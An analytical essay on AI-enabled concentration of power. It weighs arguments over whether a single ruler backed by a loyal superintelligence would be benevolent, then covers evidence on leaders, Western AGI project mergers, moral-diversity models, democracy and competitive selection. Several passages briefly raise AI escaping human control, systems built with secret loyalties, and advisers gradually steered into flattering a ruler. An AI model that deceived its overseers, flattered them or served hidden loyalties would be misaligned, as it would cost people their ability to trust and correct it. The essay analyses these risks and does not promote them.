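Herd argues that rulers have always held power in circumstances that bring out the worst in people. A king who lost his throne could expect death or torture, and so could his family. In imperial Russia, nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous, and he thinks they committed some of the worst abuses when they were short of money. (Herd says that he learned about this period by asking AI models, so it is better to treat the example as an illustration than as evidence.)

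A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, and could make every subject richer than a king at almost no personal cost. Herd observes that most people are kind to children and pets, who are at their mercy. He expects someone with secure power would usually treat subjects kindly too.

In reply, cousin_it says that people have usually fared worse the less their rulers had to answer to them. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and treated Belgians well. He owned the Congo Free State outright from 1885 to 1908, and his agents killed and mutilated people to make them gather rubber. Herd blames the rubber trade, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need. But Leopold was already one of the richest men in Europe and still wanted more, and he spent much of the profit on palaces and monuments. An AI-backed ruler with the same greed could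 at least satisfy it without using anyone's labour.

People may be no safer under a ruler who has no use for their labour. The early United States had little need for the labour of Native Americans and took their land. Herd answers that a ruler with galaxies to spare wouldn't need to take anybody's land. But the ruler would still have to choose whom to be generous to, and cousin_it points out that the ruler might create new people and like them better.

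Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has compared a dominant AI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, thinks power corrupts people mainly by shielding them from pressure to treat others well. Most of us need the help and good opinion of people about as powerful as we are, so we tend to behave decently even when we don't feel like it. If Cotton-Barratt is right, a completely secure ruler would no longer be under this pressure. The earlier example of Oman supports his view, since fear of a revolt seems to have made its sultan more generous.

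Both mechanisms could affect the same ruler, who, with nothing to fear, might imprison fewer opponents but also take less notice of what anyone else needed. Cotton-Barratt accepts that some people might stay benevolent under these conditions, but he doubts we could identify them. He also sees something wrong with taking such power even if the results are good, because everyone else would be in the position of a slave with a kindly master. His essay deliberately presents only the concerns, and he grants that a single project might still be the best option.

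#### Honest advice

Many deaths under dictatorships were caused by mistakes, and Herd thinks honest AI advice would prevent most such mistakes. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. Officials met the target by slaughtering so many animals that production then collapsed. No one in the system had much reason to tell Khrushchev the truth, whereas a loyal superintelligence would have no career to protect by hiding it.

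But cousin_it doubts that rulers would accept an adviser that second-guessed them, since they have always wanted yes-men. In 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that was causing a famine. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued for about two more years.

Herd replies that human flatterers deceive a ruler without being asked, whereas a ruler would have to order a superintelligence to flatter and would remember giving the order. That difference is real, but the order could be much subtler than a request for lies. A busy ruler might ask for shorter reports, then for fewer complaints, then for a more constructive tone, and never feel that they had asked to be deceived.

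An honest adviser would also have to decide which truths to mention. One commenter on the exchange imagined an AI that kept pointing out contradictions in the ruler's beliefs, which might turn the ruler into a philosopher. Another AI could correctly tell the same ruler that reading about Confucianism or Christianity would make them happier. Neither AI would lie, but they could produce very different rulers, so the adviser's designers would greatly influence the future.

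#### Growing wiser over centuries

Herd's most unusual claim is that secure power "probably purifies". Few people would promise never to change their minds, and a ruler would have centuries to think, talk to critics and consult the AI. If being a great hero is as easy as being a great villain, he expects most people to prefer being a hero. He thinks most rulers would end up close to utilitarianism with a strong respect for liberty, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

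But people might change in other directions. One commenter suggested that moral progress often comes from hardship, and that a ruler who could have any entertainment on request might not seek out hardship. They compared this ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up. The ruler could also come to regard other people as less real or less important, as cousin_it fears. If the ruler could alter their own mind, one bad change might remove the wish to make any more, so a long life wouldn't guarantee that they corrected their mistakes.

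When pressed, Herd gave a simpler argument that doesn't require any growth. Someone who cares about other people even slightly more than they wish them harm can just tell the AI to improve everyone's lives. This argument is more convincing than the prediction about utilitarianism, but it depends entirely on the goodwill the ruler starts with.

#### Herd's estimates

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He presents these numbers as guesses with large uncertainty. He gives almost no probability to a mediocre future because he finds it hard to believe that a ruler would choose one and never reconsider. By "good" he means that the people living in that future, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it, so a good future could still waste most of its resources.

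The risk of a very bad outcome depends on who gets power. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. If exactly 1% of people were like this, and they were eleven times as likely as anyone else to gain control, they would make up 10% of those who gained it. Selection seems weaker in ordinary organisations. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found in "Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?" (2019) that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders. But a violent struggle for control of superintelligence could favour ruthless people much more strongly than companies do when they choose managers.

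### What "roughly good" has to mean

A ruler's values could be imperfect in very different ways. One ruler might neglect people, wishing them well but caring much more about something else. Another might have good intentions but a moral blind spot, such as not recognising that some beings can suffer. A third might want to hurt people.

#### Neglect

Suppose a ruler controls 20 billion galaxies and gives 0.1% of them to the eight billion people alive today. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, each person receives about 250 million stars. An equal division of everything would give each person 250 billion. How much people lose depends on how quickly the value of extra resources diminishes.

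| How value depends on resources | Share of the possible gain that people still receive |
|---|---|
| Proportional to resources | 0.1% |
| Logarithm of resources | About 91% |
| No further benefit beyond one star each | 100% |

The middle row shows the number of doublings from the average person's current rate of energy use, about 2.4 kilowatts. Reaching the output of 250 million suns takes about 105 doublings, and reaching that of 250 billion suns takes about 115. People therefore lose only about ten of 115 doublings when the ruler keeps 99.9% of everything.

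On the logarithmic view, then, generosity takes only a small share of the ruler's resources, and a neglectful ruler is not much of a problem. If value is linear, nearly all of it depends on what the ruler does with the other 99.9%. The ruler might achieve most of what was possible by filling those galaxies with flourishing people, but would waste almost all of it by leaving them empty or covering them with monuments, even though everyone alive today would have a good standard of living.

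#### Blind spots

Diminishing returns offer much less protection when a ruler is wrong about who matters. A ruler might give every human an excellent life but, not believing that AI systems can suffer, employ a trillion miserable ones, or 125 for every human. Although an extra mansion adds little to the life of someone who has several, each extra victim suffers as much as the first. Herd includes the failure to recognise conscious AI among the main risks of his proposal, but he hopes that a ruler who gained nothing from the mistake would correct it.

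The opposite mistake could be just as bad. A ruler might fill the galaxies with artificial people who seemed happy but felt nothing. The eight billion humans would lose very little, but someone who values each additional happy life equally would think that this one error in the philosophy of mind had lost almost all of the future's potential value.

Blind spots can also concern a minority of humans. One of cousin_it's examples is a ruler who imposes conversion therapy on gay people and sincerely believes it is good for them. If many people held power, those who saw the mistake could refuse to take part, protect victims on their own territory, or offer the others something in exchange for stopping (a form of moral trade). Under a single ruler, they could only try to persuade the ruler to stop.

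#### Malice

Herd counts a person as basically good if they have more goodwill than ill will towards others. But a ruler could have more goodwill in total and still torment a few thousand people whom they hated. A ruler with vast wealth could afford to do this while also being generous to billions of others.

Even a small chance of a malicious ruler matters if the worst futures are much worse than the best are good. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a malicious ruler's world is worth −10, a 1% chance of malice gives an average of 0.89. A 10% chance gives −0.1, which is worse than having no future at all. If the worst outcomes could be this bad, Herd's own range runs from a very attractive gamble to one that nobody should take.

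To count as "roughly good", a ruler therefore needs more than above-average values. They must have some concern for everyone they could affect, no desire to hurt any group, and enough openness to discover whom they have overlooked. Someone who thinks value is linear must also require the ruler to broadly share their view of what is worth creating.

### Evidence from national leaders

A leader's effect on the economy is hard to measure because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by looking only at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, at times unrelated to the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and included 57 suitable deaths. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, leaving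 out the year of the death.

If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more across these deaths than it does at other times. Jones and Olken measured the excess with a ratio:

$$J = 1 + \frac{T\theta^2(1-\rho)}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $J$ is the actual variation in growth changes divided by the variation expected from chance, and $T$ is five years. The typical random fluctuation in annual growth, $\sigma$, is about six percentage points. The similarity between one leader and the next is $\rho$, which they set to zero, and $\theta$ is how much annual growth rises under a leader one standard deviation better than average. They found a $J$ of 1.31, which makes $\theta$ about 1.5 percentage points. If this lasted twenty years, the country would be about a third richer than under an average leader.

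The effect came from autocracies. For 29 autocrats, $J$ was 1.62, and a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For 22 democratic leaders, $J$ was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found strong effects for nine who ruled without political parties and no clear effect for fifteen who ruled with them. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests leaders matter most when nobody can restrain them.

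Jones and Olken found that growth did not consistently rise or fall when autocrats died. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, but other countries did worse after losing their ruler. The study therefore supports the view that unrestrained power widens the range of outcomes in both directions. Jones and Olken also looked for signs that power corrupts over time, but a leader's years in office did not predict how growth changed after their death.

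Later work is less favourable to autocrats. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It found no more autocrats with unusually good growth than chance would predict, but significantly more with unusually bad growth. Even the successful ones seem to have been lucky in their timing, since growth was no higher after they took office than before, whereas it fell after the unsuccessful ones took over. During Mobutu Sese Seko's 32-year rule of Zaire, the average income fell by more than half while he accumulated about $5 billion.

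William Easterly is more sceptical about giving leaders credit or blame for growth. In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), he found that growth varies far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, who showed that leaders differ but not which ones were good. If economists with decades of data can rarely tell which leaders were good for growth, predicting which dominant actor would be good for the long-run future must be much harder.

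### Experiments on power and moral behaviour

Laboratory studies test the effect of power on its holder more directly, but their results are mixed. In a well-known set of seven studies from the University of California, Berkeley, people with more power or status lied more in negotiations, cheated more to win a game and took more sweets from a jar meant for children, according to Science Focus' *Here's how the powerful lose touch with reality, according to neuroscience*.

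The original paper, by Paul Piff and colleagues in 2012, was about social class, and a rich person doesn't necessarily have power over anyone. The psychologist Gregory Francis soon objected that it was suspicious for all seven studies to succeed, given their size. "A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior" (2015), by Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle, used large surveys from several countries and generally found the opposite pattern, with people of higher class more likely to give to charity and to volunteer.

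Experiments that try to make people feel powerful, often by asking them to write about a time when they had power over somebody, have problems too. In 2012 Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that feeling powerful greatly improved people's golf putting and dart throwing. The golf result was so imprecise that the data were consistent with both an enormous effect and almost none, and later replications with more people found little or no effect. These experiments didn't test moral behavior, but if such prompts can't reliably affect a simple skill, their reported effects on honesty also deserve caution.

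Reviews that pool many studies give better evidence. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved more ethically. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping others. But the effect depended on whether other people could see what participants did, which fits Cotton-Barratt's emphasis on social pressure.

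Power may mostly strengthen the tendencies people already have. Tyler Sabey led a review of more than 400 studies that reached this conclusion, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). The marketing researcher Grigorios Lamprinakos and his colleagues similarly found that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people had been thinking about when they received it. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, distinguish holding power from feeling powerful. In their analysis of 154 papers, feeling powerful made people less inhibited, but actual power also had a direct effect that made them more cautious. These studies don't settle whether an absolute ruler would be good, but they give little support to the idea that power makes everyone worse.

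#### A ruler unlike any so far

Herd is right that none of this evidence covers the case he has in mind. Every leader in Jones and Olken's study relied on soldiers and officials, could lose office, and was mortal, which the study's design required. Power in laboratory experiments is far weaker still. Hoeft and Mill (2024), for instance, studied the abuse of power by letting one randomly chosen player in a group of four punish the others in a game about contributing to a common fund. Players in such experiments cannot take control of the laboratory, and any power they have ends with the experiment.

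A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe from rivals and might never age. They would have better information than any king and would not need anyone's cooperation. Removing fear and ignorance should improve their behaviour, but removing their dependence on others should make it worse. Past rulers who were more secure were usually less independent, because they often owed their security to allies they had to keep happy. History therefore provides few cases that show which effect is larger.

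This uncertainty doesn't support Herd's high estimate. If past behaviour is a poor guide, so is ordinary people's kindness to their children and pets, because parents and pet owners also live among neighbours who would object to cruelty.

### One Western AI project or several

Governments could face a smaller version of this choice long before anyone ruled the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs three main considerations in whether Western countries should merge their leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly every kind of mental work.

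**Racing.** Western companies have a reason to neglect safety if a competitor might overtake them, and a merger would remove most of that pressure. But competitors also expose faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could also slow several companies down without merging them. The effect of a merger on competition with China is even less clear. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

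**Security.** Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could use the model without paying to develop it. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner. Forethought thinks merging projects would probably make theft harder but also make China try harder, so it might do more to stop weaker groups than China. The government could instead protect several separate companies, or require them to protect themselves.

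Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to notice if one of them builds systems with secret loyalties. They also sell their best systems to avoid losing customers, which spreads the benefits of AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself and would probably work more closely with the president and the security services. Its founders could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it from lobbying. However, a very powerful project might ignore these rules, whereas a company can't choose to opt out of competition.

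Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad because of the risk from concentrated power. It says this guess could be wrong if, for example, governments failed to regulate competing companies or only a single project could keep its models secure.

The verdict also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Herd says he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading control if he weren't worried about misalignment, which he thinks becomes more likely as more groups race. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a permanent dictatorship would destroy half, a merger that made a takeover two percentage points less likely would be worth it only if it made a dictatorship less than four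 points more likely. Nobody has good estimates of either number, and anyone who thinks value is linear might think a dictatorship could destroy far more than half.

Forethought disagrees with people who think the question is pointless because a single project is inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of projects, but if revenues are more than twice the cost of building the system, two companies can still make a profit. Governments can work closely with private contractors without merging them. The leading company might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, but regulators could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

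Forethought expects that whether there is one project or several will matter less than how well either arrangement is set up. A single project could be limited to training and safety-testing models, and required to share them with private companies that would adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, each could need permission from a central body before training a much more capable system.

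## The case for many actors, and what competition can destroy

A kind ruler could still waste most of the universe. Few people have strong wishes about galaxies they will never visit, so a ruler chosen at random would probably leave nearly all of them empty. If thousands of people shared control, a few might care a great deal about those galaxies and could buy what the others didn't want. This is a reason to want many actors even if none of them is better than the single ruler. But many actors may also have to compete, and competition can force people to give up whatever doesn't help them win.

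### Improving the odds of good values

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many people should hold power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. It sorts powerholders into four types.

- Devoted holders want to fill as much of the universe as they can with flourishing beings of many kinds. Forethought calls them bodhisattvas, after the Buddhist figures who delay their own enlightenment to help others.
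- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers might want a happy and prosperous Milky Way but don't much care what happens beyond it. Nearly everybody in the model is an easygoer.
- Destroyers would ruin everything if they had the chance.

The author assumes that the correct values, meaning those the author would hold after careful reflection, are linear, so a second galaxy full of flourishing beings would be worth as much as the first.

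Suppose an auction allocates the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while distant galaxies stay cheap and are split between the devoted holders and the rivals. If there are $B$ devoted holders and $R$ rivals, equally rich on average, the devoted holders get $B/(B+R)$ of the distant galaxies. The future then achieves roughly the same share of all possible value.

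Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen holder is devoted and $q$ the chance that they are a rival. If we ignore destroyers, we can derive the expected value with $N$ holders in four steps.

1. The chance that one holder is neither devoted nor a rival is $1-p-q$.
2. The chance that this is true of all $N$ holders is $(1-p-q)^N$. Nobody then wants the distant galaxies, and the value achieved is close to zero.
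3. Otherwise at least one holder wants them. Each holder who does is devoted with probability $p/(p+q)$, so this is also the share that devoted holders get on average.
4. Multiplying that share by the chance that somebody wants the galaxies gives the expected value:

$$E = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

If one person in 10,000 is devoted and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler achieves 0.0001 of the possible value on average, because one ruler in 10,000 achieves all of it and the others almost none. A hundred holders achieve about 0.01, ten thousand achieve 0.43, and a million achieve 0.5. At first, each new holder adds another chance of including a devoted person. Later, extra holders bring in rivals as fast as devoted people, so the average stops rising.

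Unequal wealth among the holders does not change this average, as long as devoted holders are as rich as rivals on the whole. A devoted holder with a small fortune could buy most of the distant universe if there were no rivals. The model therefore depends on the number of people who hold power, not on the effective number of holders.

The case for many holders looks even stronger if each additional galaxy adds less value than the last. If a small share of the galaxies is nearly as good as all of them, one devoted holder is enough. The chance of having at least one is 63% with 10,000 holders and over 99.99% with 100,000.

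#### Adding destroyers

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. If $d$ is the chance that a given holder is a destroyer, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, the formula becomes

$$E = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[(1-d)^N-(1-d-p-q)^N\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance that there are no destroyers. The second subtracts the chance that there are neither destroyers nor anyone who wants the distant galaxies. The next table keeps $p$ and $q$ at one in 10,000.

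| Number of holders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value if one person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 15,000 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

The value peaks near 15,000 holders and then falls sharply. A million holders would include about ten destroyers and would have worse prospects than a single ruler.

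Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage. Its examples of such damage are a wasteful race to claim space and someone deliberately triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The other holders would probably see the danger coming, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. If precautions like this stopped 99 of every 100 destroyers, a million holders could expect 0.45 instead of 0.00002. The best number of holders therefore depends heavily on how well they can police one another.

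#### How far to trust the numbers

Forethought concludes that, considering only the effects of moral diversity, the best number of holders is between about 10,000 and a million. The author warns that this depends heavily on guesses. To estimate the share of people who are devoted, they multiply three proportions. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, 10% to 50% of those might reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those might start from the right intuitions. The resulting estimate ranges from one person in a million to one in four.

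The frequency of destroyers is even less certain. Forethought's self-described wild guess is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. With $p$ and $q$ still at one in 10,000, the best number of holders varies only from about 5,500 to about 50,000 across that range. The frequency of devoted people matters more. If devoted people and rivals were each one in a million, and destroyers one in 100,000, no number of holders could achieve more than about 3% of the possible value. If devoted people were one in a million and rivals one in a thousand, the value would level off at 0.1% of what is possible after a few thousand holders, even without destroyers.

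The model also assumes that holders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do, but the leaders of a coup would probably be more alike. If a hundred employees of an AI company seized power together and all had the same values, they would count as one holder. Ten thousand holders divided into a hundred like-minded blocs would achieve 0.01, not 0.43.

The author suspects that the true optimum is higher than the models suggest, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. The shape of the curve is a more robust result. Cutting the number of holders from billions to 10,000 would lose little value if there were no destroyers, but cutting it to a hundred would lose nearly everything. The author infers that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing a gradual concentration of wealth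 that leaves many thousands of owners.

### Trade between people with different values

The auction is a simple case of moral trade, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own values. An easygoer who owns a billion distant galaxies could swap them for one pleasant star system nearby, and a devoted holder would gladly accept. The trade works only because the two want different things. If most holders wanted all the distant galaxies for conflicting purposes, they would have much less to exchange, although they could still share inventions that let everyone use resources more efficiently.

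They might also share a second-best aim. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Each person might care more about a private project, but everyone could gain if they all paid for the shared good instead.

Suppose each of $N$ holders has one unit of resources. Let $x_i$ be what person $i$ spends on a private project, $y$ what everyone together spends on the shared good, and $m$ the value of one unit spent on the shared good relative to one unit spent privately:

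$$u_i = x_i + m\,y$$

A holder who acts alone spends everything privately and gets 1, because $m$ is less than 1. If all $N$ holders pool their resources, $y$ is $N$ and each of them gets $mN$. Pooling is therefore better for everyone when $N$ is greater than $1/m$. If people value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects, a hundred holders who pooled would get 0.1 each, but ten thousand would get 10 each. The essay on moral diversity tentatively puts $m$ between one in a million and one, with each tenfold range equally likely. In that case, a hundred holders could fund a third of such goods, ten thousand could fund two thirds, and a million could fund them all.

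More holders can also make narrower bargains possible, because each holder is more likely to find others who share their interests. Forethought imagines ten people from ten countries who value copies of themselves at 1, the glory of their nation at 0.8, and matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible at 0.11. They do best by all devoting their resources to pleasure, which gives each of them 1.1. Forethought suggests that twenty people, two from each country, would instead pair off with their compatriots, but its numbers don't support this. Pairing off would give each person 1.6, while pooling for pleasure would give each 2.2. With ten people from five countries, pairing off would be better, at 1.6 each instead of 1.1. How people's values cluster can therefore matter as much as how many people there are.

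A deal is worthwhile if $N$ is at least $1/m$, but people can still gain by breaking it. In the example with ten thousand holders, a person who secretly spent their unit on themselves while the others contributed theirs would get about 11 instead of 10. Everyone has the same incentive, and if everyone acted on it, each would get only 1. Shared goods on this scale therefore need a government or an enforceable contract.

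Trade also creates an opening for threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that a minority who cared about doing good might achieve a very good future through bargaining, but that extortion could cancel the gains or make things worse than if nobody had traded. Someone with no interest in cruelty might threaten to create suffering because people who care about everyone would give up resources to prevent it, which makes those people unusually easy to blackmail.

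### Arguing with equals

People who share power could also change one another's minds. According to Forethought, a lone dictator may hear only from people who depend on them, whereas several powerful people with different ideologies are free to disagree. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of people in power from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

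A rare moral view might also contain an insight that everyone else has missed. Suppose most people care only about conscious experience, but some other kind of good matters too. A holder of power who already believed this could use AI systems to develop the best case for it and present it to the other holders. People without power could make the same case, but they might lack the computing power or be afraid to push too hard. Holders might also ask their AI systems to defend every known moral view and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. Among about 10,000 holders, at least one would then be likely to do it, so adding more holders would bring little extra benefit.

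All of this requires powerful people to spend time with one another, not just with admirers and machines that flatter them. It also requires arguments to bring people's views closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect only limited agreement, because much of what people agree on now, such as the value of health and wealth, is useful for almost any purpose, and people can want wealth for entirely different purposes.

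Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic. People can avoid unwelcome moral truths by living alone in the desert, but their views may die with them. To win converts, they have to listen to other people's arguments. As long as isolation has drawbacks like this, open debate should favour better views, provided that better arguments spread more easily than catchy ones. Moral progress then depends on a kind of competition, and it would be much less reliable if the owner of a galaxy, with loyal AI systems for company, could ignore everyone else forever without losing anything.

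### Democracy after the end of work

Democracy is the most familiar way for people with different values to share control. One traditional argument for it is that large electorates pool scattered information. Goldstein and Salib accept that this argument may weaken as AI makes individual predictions more accurate, but they think two other arguments grow stronger.

One reason to keep power spread among many actors is that democracies can correct mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy would be best. This is more valuable when the future is harder to predict, and when leaders might live for centuries and could otherwise keep a bad policy going that long. Another reason is that elections, legislatures and legal rights let people who disagree about morality live together. Groups can bargain over laws, and rights protect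 the ones that lose. A population of ordinary humans, enhanced humans and AI systems might disagree far more than people do now.

Neither argument explains why leaders would keep holding elections once they no longer needed citizens' work. Kulveit and his co-authors rely on the political economist Hazem Beblawi's work on oil states. Beblawi argued in 1987 that governments neglect their people when income comes from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. Goldstein and Salib's main reply is that income from AI would be earned at home, and if citizens owned the systems, the government would still depend on them for tax. Citizens could then threaten to stop production, much as workers can threaten to strike.

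This is a good reply if ownership is widespread. If five companies owned all the AI, only their five boards could threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could then tax, regulate or seize those companies, and that redistribution would spread ownership more widely. But this assumes that voters already control the government, which is the point in dispute. A state with automated police could also take over the machines of any owner who refused to pay, however many owners there were.

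Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) offers a different explanation of why elites share power. When a revolt looks likely, the rich want to promise higher taxes on themselves, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the rich can't easily take the vote back. If revolt became impossible, the rich would have no reason to make the promise. Goldstein and Salib think revolt may remain possible, because weapons could become cheaper or because AI systems with goals of their own could demand a share. Cheaper weapons would endanger everybody, as with the virus in Trammell and Patel's argument, and the AI systems would be a powerful new party with no particular reason to defend human voters.

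Error correction in a democracy depends on election losers leaving office. Suppose a party values a term in government at 1 and a term in opposition at 0.4, and expects to win half of all elections. If it always accepts the results, it averages 0.7 per term. If it refuses to leave after a loss, it gets 1 per term if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so refusing is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 70%. Soldiers and officials who might disobey usually keep that chance well below 70%, but an army of machines loyal to the government could raise it almost to 100%. Democracy could survive such an army if the machines obeyed election results and court orders instead of the people in office. Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy are good reasons to build machines that way, but they don't show that anyone will.

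Because AI systems can be copied, giving each one a vote would let whoever could afford the most computers create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the total share of AI votes, excluding systems that merely do what their owners want, limiting how fast systems can reproduce, or requiring random variation in the views of new ones. The last proposal addresses the same difficulty as the example of the hundred employees in the coup, since a million identical voters would add nothing to the variety of values among those in control.

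### What competition selects for

The moral diversity model treats people's values as fixed. Over long periods, competition could change which values exist, because people who spend all their resources on growth come to own more than people who spend some on what they care about.

The difference in growth rates doesn't have to be large. Suppose holders who spend part of their income on art, family or charity own 99% of the world's resources, and their wealth grows by 2% a year. The other holders reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 3%. The first group's share falls below 1% after about 940 years. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, it would take about 9,500 years, which is still very short compared with the billions of years civilisation might last.

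In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines where such a process might lead. Minds running as software could copy themselves quickly and edit their own abilities. They might replace one part of themselves after another with more efficient specialised programs until nothing conscious was left, even though the economy kept growing. In a milder scenario they remain conscious, but those that spend time on humour, love or games lose out to those that only work. Bostrom thinks that people may have evolved to enjoy art and play partly because these show off health and intelligence, and that an easier test of ability could make them pointless. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which traits evolution favours.

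*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) names the general pattern after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profits. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's waste, and if every farm installs one, each earns $700. But any farmer who switches theirs off saves $300 and loses only $1. All the farmers have this incentive, and if they all follow it, they earn nothing again.

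Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination have held them back so far, but he expects technology to weaken some of these restraints. An authoritarian country couldn't escape alone, because it would have to compete with foreign rivals willing to sacrifice the values it was trying to protect. He therefore hopes for a power strong enough to protect human values everywhere, which he calls a Gardener, although he recognises that central control can also produce a dictator like Stalin.

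Two replies question how general the pattern is. *Moloch*, a response to the essay on LessWrong, points out that a process that selects for one thing need not destroy everything else. Elections, for example, select people who can win votes, but very different people can do that, so many other qualities survive. This holds when there are many ways to succeed, but there may be fewer as competitors get better at finding the most efficient one.

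*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's argument assumes complete selfishness, and that the outlook improves if people are even 5% unselfish. If each farmer counts a dollar lost by somebody else as 5 cents of their own, a farmer who switches off their filter costs the other 999 farmers $1 each and counts this as a loss of about $50, still far less than the $299 they gain. In a lake with over 6,000 farms, the same concern would be enough to make them keep the filter on. A little altruism can therefore change what people do when an action hurts many others at once. But it doesn't stop selection. If farmers without that concern earned more and bought out the others, the concern would become rarer.

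### Three ways to avoid it

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory. Most people probably wouldn't have chosen the change, but nobody could have prevented it.

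Many customs that give no competitive advantage survive today, but Assadi thinks this may be temporary. Technology now changes too fast for selection to find the best way of living with any one set of tools. If progress eventually stopped, there would be enough time for that to happen. Population growth might also use up the surplus that lets people pursue anything besides survival.

Any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future.

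- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Independent actors could coordinate well enough to enforce such bans themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound by multiplying the chances that each condition fails:

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C)$$

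Here $G$ stands for world government, $C$ for strong coordination and $D$ for a strong defensive advantage. The formula gives only a lower bound because a world government might fail to use its power, or might choose to let competition run. The calculation ignores the possibility that people die out or lose control to AI first. If each condition has a 50% chance of failing, the bound is 12.5%. Lowering it to 1% would require about 78% confidence at every stage that the condition would hold. Assadi says that dismissing the danger requires a very specific set of confident beliefs. These figures support him if dismissing it means treating it as almost impossible, but moderate confidence at each stage is enough to make the bound quite small.

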